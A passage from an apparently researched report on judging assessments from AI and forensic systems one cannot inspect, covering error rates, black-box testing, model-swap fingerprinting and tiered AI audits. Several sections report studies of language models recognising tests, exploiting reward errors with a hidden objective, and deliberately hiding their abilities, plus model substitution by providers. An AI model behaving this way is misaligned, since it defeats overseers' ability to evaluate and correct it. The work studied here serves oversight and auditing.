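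Sterlingov's defense argued that nobody knew how often Reactor grouped the wrong addresses. According to CoinDesk, Elizabeth Bisbee, the head of investigations at a Chainalysis subsidiary, said at a 2023 hearing that she was unaware of scientific evidence for its accuracy and could not give its false positive rate. Judge Randolph Moss still admitted the evidence in February 2024. He counted the missing error rate against Reactor but found enough other support, including published research on the grouping rules and investigators' experience of confirming Reactor's results by other means. The jury convicted Sterlingov, and he was sentenced to twelve and a half years.

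That ruling is defensible under *Daubert*, where the error rate is only one factor. But it doesn't give a relying party a number to use in Bayes' rule. Investigators who say that the software has rarely been wrong are describing only the errors they noticed, and an investigator who follows a wrong lead may drop it without recording why. The verdict doesn't measure the software's accuracy either, because prosecutors had other evidence.

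Cybercheck, unlike Reactor, came with an accuracy figure, but the figure turned out to be less useful than having none. The Canadian company Global Intelligence sold Cybercheck to American police as a machine-learning tool that could place a suspect at a crime scene by searching public data for traces of the suspect's devices. NBC News reported in 2024 that police had used it in nearly 8,000 cases across 40 states. Its creator, Adam Mosher, testified that it was more than 90% accurate.

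Defense lawyers asked Mosher how he knew. One New York judge barred the evidence because prosecutors had not shown that Cybercheck was reliable or well accepted, and an Ohio judge blocked an analysis after Mosher refused to disclose the method. In an Akron murder case, according to the defense, the company had issued two reports that were essentially the same except for the date they placed the suspect at the scene. A system that measures something shouldn't find the same traces on two different dates.

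Bitcoin transactions are public, so a skeptical expert can look up the transaction that joined two addresses and see whether the grouping makes sense, even without Reactor. Cybercheck's readers had no comparable way to find the signal that supposedly placed a phone at a scene, so they had to rely on the claimed accuracy. That figure, "above 90%", also doesn't distinguish a detection rate from a false-alarm rate. If 95% of the people in a test are innocent, a program that clears everybody is 95% accurate but detects none of the guilty.

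### Whether measured performance is enough

Some people would accept an excellent validation study from the partner even if nobody could explain how the software reaches its conclusions. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine often works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, and a careful trial is better evidence for a drug than a plausible story about why it should work. The committee's note on Rule 707 takes a more cautious version of this position. If nobody can explain a system, the court should usually find that the side offering the evidence hasn't proved it reliable, but an expert can overcome that by explaining the system's training and showing a low error rate in validation studies.

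In articles from 2023 and 2024, law professor Brandon Garrett and computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argue that criminal justice should use interpretable systems, whose calculations a person can follow, unless the government can justify using something else. A defendant's access to the source code is a separate matter, since code can be public and still incomprehensible. Garrett and Rudin reject the assumption that interpretable systems must be less accurate. Rudin and colleagues had earlier built a model that predicts rearrest from a few rules about age, sex and prior offenses. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use.

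Their argument is strong for problems like that one, where the input is a short list of facts. A customs agency that scores ships by route, owner and age probably doesn't need an opaque model. The argument is much weaker when the system has to read a handwritten manifest in a foreign language. No one has built an interpretable system that reads documents nearly as well as a large language model, so insisting on one would mean giving up many correct alarms.

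It is more useful to compare performance on cases unlike those in the validation study, because those are the cases a relying party usually has. A system that did well in validation can do much worse on them. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.93 on new images from the same hospital systems but 0.82 on images from a third. The network could tell almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from. Pneumonia was far more common in one of the original two than in the other, so the network could use an image's source as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

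Interpretability can reveal mistakes that a validation study would miss, before anyone gets hurt. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Doctors could read how the model worked, and they saw that it treated asthma as a sign of low risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Using the rule to decide whom to send home would have killed people, even though a validation study with more patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed it.

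But people who can read a model may still fail to notice when it is wrong. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict New York apartment prices with help from a model. Only some could see its few inputs and how it weighted them. On unusual apartments, where the model made a large mistake, those people were worse at correcting the error. The researchers suspected that the extra detail overloaded them. The participants were ordinary volunteers, while Caruana's doctors were specialists examining a model without time pressure. An analyst with an hour to decide about a freighter may be closer to the volunteers.

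If the study closely matches the case, measured performance should be enough for most uses without an explanation. As the match gets worse, the error rate becomes less informative and the system's rules become more valuable, because an expert can check whether they still make sense for a handwritten manifest. The partner may refuse to share those rules, since a smuggler could use them too. The coalition member then has to judge the alarm using an error rate measured on a different kind of ship.

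### Questions for the 2% false-alarm rate

Suppose the partner agrees to answer questions about its study, and says that the software raised 10 false alarms on 500 clean ships.

| Question | An answer that would weaken the 2% |
|---|---|
| How did you know the ships were clean? | Nobody had ever found anything on them |
| What were they carrying? | Mostly grain and cars |
| Did you leave out any results? | Yes, 100 clean ships on which the software answered "unclear" |
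| Who ran the test, and who chose the alarm threshold? | The developer, who chose it after seeing the results |
| Was it the version and type of document used here? | Same version, but only typed English manifests |
| How many other tests did you run? | Several, with worse results |
| Does the 2% include the analyst's decisions? | No, only the software's |

Leaving out the "unclear" results can make a report seem more reliable than it is. Suppose that in real use an analyst looks at each "unclear" ship and reports half of them as suspicious. Counting those ships, the test had 600 clean ships and would have produced 60 false alarms, a rate of 10%. If the detection rate stays at 90% and the chance of a report regardless, d, stays at 5%, the probability that the freighter carries prohibited cargo falls from 12% to about 6%.

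The ships' cargo may matter even more. Suppose 450 of the 500 clean ships carried grain or cars, and the software raised one false alarm among them. The other 50 carried machine parts, and it raised nine. The average false alarm rate is still 2%, but the rate for ships carrying machine parts is 18%, which lowers the probability to about 4%. The 18% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 50 ships. Smuggling may also be more common on ships that list machine parts. If the prior for those ships is 3% instead of 1%, the probability rises to 11%. The coalition member should take the prior and the false alarm rate from the same kind of ship, or it will combine a prior for all ships with an error rate for a few of them.

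If the partner won't answer, the coalition member can calculate the highest false-alarm rate it could tolerate. With a 1% prior and a d of 5%, the port inspection is worthwhile as long as the rate for ships like this one is below about 14%. A customs officer who has seen how the software handles machine parts might be able to vouch for that without knowing whether the rate is 2% or 6%. Boarding couldn't be justified by any validation study, because with that prior and that d the probability can't exceed about 17%, however accurate the software is.

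## Testing the system from outside with your own cases

A partner that won't explain how it measured its 2% false-alarm rate may still agree to answer questions about other ships. The coalition member then has black-box access and can measure the rate itself, using handwritten manifests and machine parts if the partner's validation study left those out. Testing needs to start months before any freighter is at sea, because a useful test takes far longer than the few hours before a boarding.

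### Setting up the test

Suppose the coalition member uses customs files to pick 149 ships that officers emptied and found clean. It sends the ships' manifests to the partner a few at a time, mixed in with its everyday requests to check ships. The partner shouldn't be able to tell which requests are tests, because people take more care than usual when they know they are handling one.

Mixing the cases in this way tests the partner's analysts as well as the software. If the analysts ask leading questions or forward only the most alarming of several runs, they will add false alarms to the count. You can therefore measure part of d, the chance of a report regardless of what the system finds, but not the chance that the partner would lie about one particular ship.

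The partner should agree in advance that some requests will be tests. Otherwise it will feel deceived when it finds out, and another navy might act on an alarm about a test case before anyone can cancel it.

The coalition member has to decide how to score the test before the first answer arrives, including how many cases it will send, how many errors it will accept and whether "unclear" counts as an alarm. It can send the partner a hash commitment to the scoring rules and the correct answers, then reveal both at the end, so that neither side can accuse the other of changing the standard partway through.

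Keeping the cases secret is harder, because the coalition member reveals each manifest by sending it. The partner can store the manifest, work out the right answer and train the next version of its system on it. Each case is safe to use only once, so a coalition member that wants to test again next year needs another 149 ships.

### How many clean ships it takes

If the true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of getting through n clean ships without a false alarm is (1 − f)ⁿ. The coalition member wants a test that a system with a rate of 2% would pass no more than 5% of the time, so it needs 0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms gives:

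n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.98 = 148.3

So it needs 149 ships. Dividing 3 by the rate gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

Statisticians call this 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%, meaning that a system with a rate of 2% or more would fail the test at least 95 times in 100. The chance that a system that passes has a rate below 2% need not be 95%, because it also depends on how good the coalition member had reason to think the system was beforehand.

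A test that allows one false alarm has to include the chance of exactly one:

(1 − f)ⁿ + n × f × (1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

For a rate of 2%, that takes 236 ships. The last two columns of the table show how often a very good system, with a true rate of 0.5%, would pass each test.

| To show a rate below | Ships, no errors allowed | Ships, one error allowed | 0.5% system passes, no errors | 0.5% system passes, one error |
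|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 20 | 32 | 90% | 99% |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 47% | 67% |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 22% | 32% |

A test that allows no errors needs fewer cases but fails many good systems. It also has a 95% chance of failing a system whose error rate is exactly the 2% that the partner claimed, so a failure doesn't show that the partner lied. Extending the test to 236 ships after a single false alarm at ship 90, and then using the more lenient rule, raises the chance that a 2% system passes from 5% to about 7.5%. Repeated extensions would raise it further.

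The top row is there because the port inspection was worthwhile at any false-alarm rate below about 14%, given a 1% prior and a d of 5%. The coalition member can establish that the rate is below this limit with 20 clean ships, so it shouldn't spend a year on a larger test if it is only considering an inspection.

These numbers hold only if the cases are independent and resemble the freighter. If one clerk filled in all 149 manifests, the test mostly shows how the software handles that clerk's manifests. To show a rate below 2% for machine parts as well as for grain, the coalition member needs 149 ships of each.

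### Rare cargoes

The same formula applies to the detection rate, with guilty ships in place of clean ones. To show that it catches more than 90% of guilty ships, the system must flag 29 of them without a miss. If one ship in a hundred is guilty, customs officers would have to search about 2,900 at random to find that many.

For the most dangerous cargoes, there may never be enough known cases to test the system well. Suppose the coalition member knows of five past shipments of nuclear components and the system catches all five. The member can be 95% confident only that the detection rate is above 55%. False alarms can be just as hard to measure when a single one could be catastrophic. Showing with the same confidence that a missile-warning system raises a false alarm on fewer than one day in 10,000 would take about 30,000 days without a false alarm, or 82 years.

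Testers therefore use famous old cases or invent new ones. Old cases are realistic, but the system may have been trained on accounts of them. A language model that flags a ship from a well-known smuggling trial may be repeating the verdict from its training data. Old cases also include only smugglers who got caught, and they may have been more careless than the rest. The coalition member can check for memorization by separately scoring cases that became public after the model's training ended. If the system does much worse on those, its score on the older cases is weak evidence of how well it judges new ones.

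An invented case can't be in the training data, but it may be too easy. Someone who writes a fake manifest for centrifuge parts knows what is suspicious about it and will tend to make that obvious. It is probably better to take an unpublished manifest from a clean ship and change one line from a tractor part to a controlled part. The weights and tariff codes must change to match, or the system might flag the inconsistency instead of the part. Before using the altered manifests, the coalition member could ask a customs officer to pick them out from a pile of real ones, because if the officer can, the software may be able to as well.

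### How NIST tests face recognition

NIST, the US agency that reviewed DNA mixture interpretation, has run the best-known outside tests of closed software for over two decades. It avoids revealing its cases to developers by running their software itself. For a 2024 test of face recognition in video, developers fitted their programs to a published interface, encrypted them and sent them to NIST, according to *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024). NIST then runs each program on images that the developers have never seen. It supplies no training images and forbids the software to adapt to the test images. Patrick Grother, a NIST scientist, told Route Fifty in *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that hidden images are "the gold standard" because they reduce the opportunities to cheat.

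Test results let a buyer trust a developer it has never heard of, without anyone having to see the developer's code. *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026) reports that a "mystery" American company called TrueSight Laboratories rose sharply in the rankings in September 2026.

NIST tests how well face recognition software can tell whether two photographs show the same person and, separately, how well it can find a face in a large database. More than 350 algorithms have entered the two-photograph test. According to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, an algorithm that ranked only 112th on border photographs failed to match photographs of the same person 1.08% of the time, at a threshold that allows one false match in a million.

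The formula above requires about three million comparisons without an error to show a false-match rate that low. NIST can run that many because any two photographs of different people make a test case, so 2,500 photographs make over three million pairs, though the pairs aren't fully independent. This method doesn't work for ships, because each clean ship is only one case and somebody has to empty it.

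Searching a database is harder, because the software has to reject millions of wrong faces at once. In one round, the best program missed 0.12% of the people who were in a database of 12 million mugshots and raised a false alarm in 0.3% of searches for people who weren't, according to Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*. Neurotechnology's own program missed 0.65%. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it ranks first in the mugshot searches. It also said it had cut its errors by more than 40% since 2025 in a different test, which matches visa and border photographs. Both companies are advertising, but NIST publishes the rankings, so an exaggeration would be easy to catch.

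### What the NIST scores leave out

Police who cite these scores usually have worse photographs than those used in the tests. In *Face Recognition*, a June talk, Grother (2026) joked that a search will succeed "100% of the time" if the software is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, the stored photograph isn't too old, and the image is unmanipulated and of adequate quality. The remaining errors come mostly from very poor images, long time gaps between photographs, children and injuries. One program he showed missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when the stored photograph was ten years old and dated from their early teens.

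Poor images can also cause false matches. Grother showed that when faces shrink to 32 by 24 pixels, different people can get high similarity scores, so a blurry picture like the one in the St. Louis case may match the wrong man instead of matching nobody. Automatically screening out bad pictures doesn't fully solve the problem. *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) reports that low quality scores don't always predict failed matches. NIST's video test included footage shot from 300 meters or more, but a good score on mugshots implies little about footage like that.

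An average can also hide a group for whom the software does badly. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes searches with 858,098 photographs, in which one program raised false alarms about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. Part of the gap arose because the database held more than three times as many East Asian women, which gave the program more chances to pick a wrong one, so NIST warns that the rates don't carry over to other databases. Still, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that disparities persisted in the September 2026 results for comparing two photographs.

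The biggest omission from the benchmarks is probably the operator. Police often set the software to return a fixed number of faces, such as the best eight, however weak the resemblance. If the culprit isn't in the database, all eight are wrong. Grother puts the algorithm's false-alarm rate in that case at 100%, so avoiding a false match depends on the person reviewing the faces rejecting them all. Comparing photographs of strangers is hard, and people do it worse when tired, rushed or untrained. Grother describes the real system as "algorithm + human" and gives the wrongful arrests of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey as examples. He also says the benchmarks aren't a certification. When a police department quotes a 0.12% miss rate, that figure covers only the algorithm.

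### Whether the tested model is still the one answering

The programs on NIST's leaderboard are prototypes that developers choose to submit, and a customer may be running much older software. Grother gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two programs from 2014 failed to match them, while programs from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly. A police department with a contract from 2014 gets no benefit from its supplier's latest score.

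The problem is worse with black-box access because the software stays on the partner's computers. The partner could pass the test in March with its best model, then use a cheaper one in June to answer the question about the freighter. It could also change the model unintentionally through a routine update.

Since 2025, researchers have developed ways to detect such swaps from the answers alone, mostly for customers who pay a company for one language model and may be getting another. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that checking accuracy isn't enough, because a substitute can be about as accurate as the original or handle only some of the requests. Instead, the tester records patterns in a model's answers as a fingerprint and compares later answers with it. *KBF* (2026), for instance, bases the fingerprint on the limits of the model's knowledge.

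These methods work well when every answer comes from the wrong model and much less well when only some do. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) describes an experiment in which a relay swapped the model partway through a conversation. After eight further answers, the test detected the swap every time if all the answers came from the substitute, 78% to 79% of the time if about half did, and about 35% of the time if a quarter did. It wrongly flagged 1% to 11% of conversations with no swap. The method in *API-TAIL* (2026) was tested with 200 questions on a substitute that supplied a tenth of the answers. It detected the substitute 33% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the questions, with a false alarm rate below 10%.

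As with an alarm about a ship, the chance that a positive result is correct therefore depends on how common the problem is and how often the test raises false alarms. Suppose a substitute supplies half the answers in one conversation in twenty. If the test wrongly flags 11% of honest conversations, only about 27% of its alarms are correct, but if it wrongly flags 1%, about 80% are. Some tests also react to harmless changes in settings. One of the more sensitive scores in *Contagious Fingerprints* rejected every conversation after a change in temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The coalition member should therefore respond to an alarm by asking the partner what changed.

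When the system is secret, the coalition member also has no genuine copy of it to fingerprint. It can notice that June's answers differ from March's, but it can't tell whether the model in March was the one the partner named. And if the partner used a different model only for the freighter, no amount of testing on other ships would reveal it.

Deliberate deception is even harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes dishonest providers who mix answers from two models, or who recognize test questions and send those to the better model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) concludes that fingerprints help catch unintended changes, but that proving a model's identity is much harder when the provider is motivated to deceive. Publishing the test questions would let others repeat the check, but would also let the provider prepare for them.

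### Behaving well for the test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position. The software switched on the full pollution controls during a test and reduced them on the road. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove two of the company's models on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. The cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 35 times the legal limit. American regulators accused Volkswagen in September 2015, and the company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

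The laboratory measurements had been accurate, but they described only how the cars behaved in laboratories, so more measurements of the same kind would have produced more passes. The partner could cheat in much the same way by giving its best analysts anything that looks like a test.

AI models can also recognize tests without being programmed to. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading language models could often distinguish test conversations from real ones, though not quite as well as people could. The same year, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models secretly broke rules less often when they wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The models of 2026 are much more capable and are unlikely to be worse at recognizing tests.

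It's unclear how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested matters for cargo screening. The 2025 work on covert rule-breaking concerned conduct, which may improve when a model believes someone is watching. Reading a manifest depends mostly on skill, and a model that can't read the handwriting won't do any better in a test. But the threshold for raising an alarm depends partly on caution, and a model that suspects a test could well be more careful about flagging a clean ship.

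The coalition member can copy the road test by asking the partner about every ship bound for its ports, recording the answers, and only then picking ships at random for customs officers to empty. Neither the partner nor the software can give the test cases special treatment, because nobody has chosen them when the partner answers. The searches are expensive, but they give the coalition member a rough estimate of how many ships carry prohibited cargo, which it needs for the prior.

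### How far a clean result carries over

Suppose the system raises no false alarms on 149 clean ships like the freighter, and the coalition member cautiously takes its rate to be 2%. There is still some chance, q, that the result doesn't apply to the freighter, because the partner used another model or the system behaved differently when it wasn't being tested. If the false-alarm rate would then be g, the rate to use is:

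(1 − q) × 2% + q × g

Here g is 18% (the rate for machine parts in the earlier example), the detection rate is still 90%, the prior is 1%, and d is 5%. A 10% chance that the test doesn't apply then lowers the probability of prohibited cargo from 12% to about 10%. A 50% chance lowers it to about 6%, which still justifies the port inspection.

Boarding is much more sensitive to q. Suppose an informant has raised the prior to 10%, the coalition member trusts the partner enough to put d at 1%, and no port will inspect the ship. If the test result is certain to apply, the probability is 77%, just above the 75% that boarding requires. If there is a 10% chance that it doesn't apply, the probability is 69%, and the coalition member should not board. To justify boarding, it would have to reduce q to about 2%, which it can't do from the system's answers alone when the partner might have swapped the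 model for a single ship. It would need an inspector with deeper access, or cryptographic proof of which model ran.

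## Having a trusted third party inspect the system

A partner that won't let the coalition member inspect its system may still let a third party do so. A laboratory from a neutral country could read the logs on the partner's premises and tell the coalition member only whether the partner has described the freighter assessment truthfully. Companies open their books to financial auditors on similar terms. An inspector can answer questions that no outside test can, such as whether the partner swapped models for a single ship. But the coalition member has to trust the inspector too, and an inspector can see too little, be fooled or have reasons to please the partner.

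### What deeper access reveals

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) places gray-box access between black-box and white-box access. A gray-box inspector sees some of the system's internals, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word, and may be able to train the model further on chosen examples.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment in March 2025 that comes close to comparing these levels directly. They trained a language model to exploit errors in the program that scored its answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where chocolate didn't belong. Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. Three of them had its internal parameters and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only ask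 the model questions and failed to find it. The experiment involved only one model and four teams. We also can't tell whether the parameters or the data mattered more, because the successful teams had both.

White-box access helps less if the inspector can't use it well. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviors, such as secret political loyalties, for AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark. They gave an AI investigator different tools for finding these behaviors. Tools that read a model's internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with black-box tools that generated a wide variety of questions.

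Deliberate underperformance is harder still to detect. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the results of a game in which one team trained some of five models to hide their abilities and another team tried to identify them. Questioning the models failed when they convincingly imitated weaker ones. Examining the models' internals looked more promising but wasn't reliable. Training a model on a single correct example consistently brought out hidden ability, but it also improved some honest models, so an inspector who relied on it would make false accusations.

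These experiments support asking for more than black-box access, but not treating white-box access as a guarantee. They also tested a different task from the one the coalition member needs done. An inspector might find a hidden objective in the model's parameters, but the parameters don't record how many times the partner ran the freighter's manifest. The inspector needs the logs for that, and a clerk who can read them may be more useful than an expert on neural networks.

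### The four AI Assurance Levels

An inspector's approval can be based on anything from a few weeks of questions to years inside the company. To make the difference explicit, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most advanced models. The cost estimates are very uncertain, as the paper acknowledges, and the last column gives its forecast from January 2026.

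| Level | Access | Time and cost | Can detect | Can miss | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Gray-box access; samples of logs and training data; staff interviews | Months; $1 million or more | Sloppiness; cherry-picked results; policies that staff ignore | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
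| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; any record or employee | Years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring; collusion; compromised hardware | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise visits | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027 |

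The forecasts depended on investment that may not have been made. AAL-2 required standard methods and agreed ways to protect trade secrets, but in May 2026 Hurel and colleagues still found no shared international standard for outside access. A proposal from Hungary to put EU safety teams inside AI companies had not been adopted as of this autumn. A relying party today can realistically ask for AAL-1 and perhaps parts of AAL-2.

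AAL-2 is probably the right level for auditing an ally's system. An ally is more likely to be careless or to cherry-pick than to run an elaborate fraud, and an AAL-2 audit can detect carelessness and cherry-picking. The auditor also checks that the audited model is the one in use by comparing it with a genuine copy, which the coalition member didn't have when it tested from outside.

A regulator could start with AAL-2 too, but should aim for AAL-3 when a company gains a lot by cutting corners, because AAL-2 is based on the assumption that nobody is actively deceiving the auditor. A regulator is also more likely than an ally to get AAL-3, since it can make years of access a condition of doing business.

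Relying on an adversary's assessment calls for AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues concede that even AAL-3 wouldn't satisfy someone who expects the company to exploit every opportunity to cheat. They described AAL-4 with agreements between the United States and China in mind. Nobody can provide AAL-4 yet, so a relying party should believe an adversary's assessment only as far as it can check the conclusion itself.

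### Vouching for one assessment

An audit of the company behind the cargo software could find excellent engineering and still leave open whether somebody forged this freighter's manifest. To vouch for the assessment, an inspector would also have to:

1. confirm that the version that ran is the one that auditors examined
2. look at the original manifest and find out how the partner got it
3. obtain the logs of every run on this ship, including runs that raised no alarm
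4. run the same manifest again several times, with the partner's wording and with a neutral question
5. compare the software's answer with the text that the coalition member received
6. check that the error rates come from ships like this one

Repeating the run takes few resources and can be very informative. If only 2 of 20 repeat runs raise an alarm, a partner that says it ran the software once had roughly a one in ten chance of getting the alarm it reported. It may have been lucky or may have rerun the software until it got an alarm. If all 20 runs raise an alarm, it is much less likely that the partner picked out a favorable run, although software that misreads the handwriting the same way every time would produce the same result.

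Logs are useful only if they are complete. The inspector could compare them with the partner's records of computing use, since a run that someone deleted from the log still used computing time. Brundage and colleagues recommend the same comparison, on a much larger scale, for finding training runs that a company hasn't disclosed.

As with outside tests, preparation has to start long before the alarm. An inspector who already knows the system could probably check most of the items on this list in an afternoon. Tracing the origin of the manifest could take longer, because it may mean questioning an informant in another country.

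### What the owner risks by letting someone in

The partner has good reasons to hesitate. Hurel and colleagues wrote a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, with support from Google. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from AI companies, and lists seven security risks. An outsider might copy the model, learn enough about how its owner built it to make a similar one, alter it, or trick it into ignoring its safety rules. Someone might also leak material by accident, steal an inspector's login, or keep using access after the inspection has ended.

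Their matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each risk. A dash means that they saw no relevant connection.

| Access to | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | medium | low | – | high | low | medium | medium |
| Internals, to read | high | medium | – | medium | high | medium | – |
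| Internals, to change | medium | – | high | high | medium | medium | high |
| Settings | – | – | low | medium | medium | medium | medium |
| Training data | – | high | medium | low | high | medium | – |
| Test data and results | – | medium | low | medium | high | medium | – |
| Connected tools | – | – | – | medium | – | – | high |
| Computing hardware | medium | low | medium | low | medium | high | high |

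Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical. Their examples mostly come from other settings. In the closest one, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in 2023, and the whole model ended up on a public file-sharing network. The study also leaves out access by government regulators, so a regulator can use its list of risks but cannot assume that the ratings apply.

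The matrix is encouraging for the freighter, because the inspector mostly needs settings, test results and logs. Settings and test results have no rating for theft. Their main danger is accidental exposure, which careful handling can reduce. The training method that worked in AISI's game, however, requires permission to change the model, which Hurel and colleagues consider the riskiest kind of access. A partner could reasonably allow it only on a copy that never leaves the building.

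Most of the proposed safeguards are familiar from computer security. The owner can let inspectors work in an environment that prevents them from exporting anything, require physical security keys, and make logins expire automatically. Both sides can agree on security screening, prompt reports of any leak, and destruction of the data afterwards.

Hurel and colleagues suggest that the system's owner review the pattern of an inspector's questions to catch attempts to copy the model. Brundage and colleagues instead want a test environment that the owner can't watch, because an owner who sees the questions can prepare for them before the next inspection. A workable compromise might be to record everything but keep the record sealed until the inspector has finished, unless an automatic check detects possible theft.

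### Mythos, tested in Britain and feared in Frankfurt

The AI Security Institute (AISI) was one of the few outside bodies that could test Claude Mythos Preview when Anthropic restricted access to it in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. AISI also gave it a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

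AISI said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, because its test network had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off security alerts. The model also failed to finish a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment.

Anthropic later gave the AI Security Institute (AISI) a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version took over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and solved the industrial simulation in 3 of 10. The rise from three network takeovers to six could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of the nine total successes about 18% of the time. But it also solved the industrial simulation, which the earlier version had failed to do, so a real improvement is more likely. AISI's first result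 was out of date within weeks or months, even though the product's name had not changed.

Most European authorities couldn't run such tests. The US government at first barred Anthropic from offering the model to foreign customers, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). In June, Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* notes that the EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model. Euronews (2026) described Brussels as "reduced to negotiating access with the US".

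On 7 July, the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, wrote to their chief executives about AI-enabled attacks and asked for action plans by 31 October. According to the law firm Linklaters (2026), the ECB wanted the plans to cover faster repair of software flaws and closer attention to systems exposed to the internet, followed by longer-term work on modernization and recovery. The ECB had apparently not tested Mythos when it wrote, and TechCentral.ie's *ECB requires banks to submit AI cyber strategy by 31 October* (2026) reports that restrictions on some versions kept the banks from using them.

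The ECB was right to act on someone else's evidence, because the measures it asked for would be worth taking even if the model were much weaker than AISI found. Its letter is like the port inspection, where a mistake does little harm. The software flaws found by Mythos and reported to maintainers were further evidence. An order to disconnect payment systems would have needed a much higher probability that the threat was real. Because large banks have defenders, it would also have depended on whether the model could succeed against them, a question AISI left open.

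ENISA had access to a later model, Mythos 5, by 10 September. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) says this was three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) adds that ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models. But Anthropic had by then produced Mythos 5.1, which ENISA couldn't yet use, so it was testing an older model.

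The European Commission wants to make access less dependent on such negotiations. In its July action plan, quoted by The Record, it complains that "provider-specific and often non-European decisions" increasingly determine who gets access. The Commission and ENISA are due to publish non-binding guidance on access by the end of 2026. The EU also plans its own capacity to evaluate models, which the European Commission (2026) expects to be operational in 2027.

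### Relying on another country's inspector

A European official who used AISI's findings had to trust that Anthropic had supplied the right version of the model, that AISI had tested it competently, and that the published account left out nothing important. AISI helped by publishing the number of attempts, the limits on computing and the failures. But the official couldn't add a test to the simulations AISI had chosen for its own purposes. A bank supervisor who wanted to know how the model would perform against a typical bank's defenses could only ask for that test to be run.

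The freighter shows how much the extra link can matter. Suppose an informant has raised the prior to 10%, no port will inspect the ship, and d, the chance that the report would have come whatever the system found, is 5%. Without an inspector, the probability of prohibited cargo is 59%, well below the 75% needed for boarding. Now an inspector approves the report. Write m for the share of reports sent regardless that would still get past the inspector, and assume that the inspector never objects to an honest one. The likelihood ratio becomes:

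[d × m + (1 − d) × h] / [d × m + (1 − d) × f]

If h and f stay at the partner's 90% and 2%, an inspector who stops four out of five such reports (m = 0.2) raises the ratio from about 13 to about 30 and the probability to 77%, which is high enough to board.

But suppose the inspector works for the partner's government, and there is a 10% chance that it would approve such a report on orders. Then m is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, and the probability falls to 74.5%, just short of the threshold. A 50% chance of such orders would lower it to 67%. Boarding is justified only if the inspector stops at least 74% of such reports.

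The chance of such orders is easy to underestimate. If the partner wants the ship stopped regardless of the evidence and pressures its analysts to support that, it would probably pressure its inspectors too. A long record of honest inspections in routine cases provides only limited reassurance, because it doesn't show how an inspector would behave under that pressure. An inspector from a country with no interest in the freighter provides more reassurance, even if that inspector is somewhat less skilled.

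### How bank supervisors inspect other people's models

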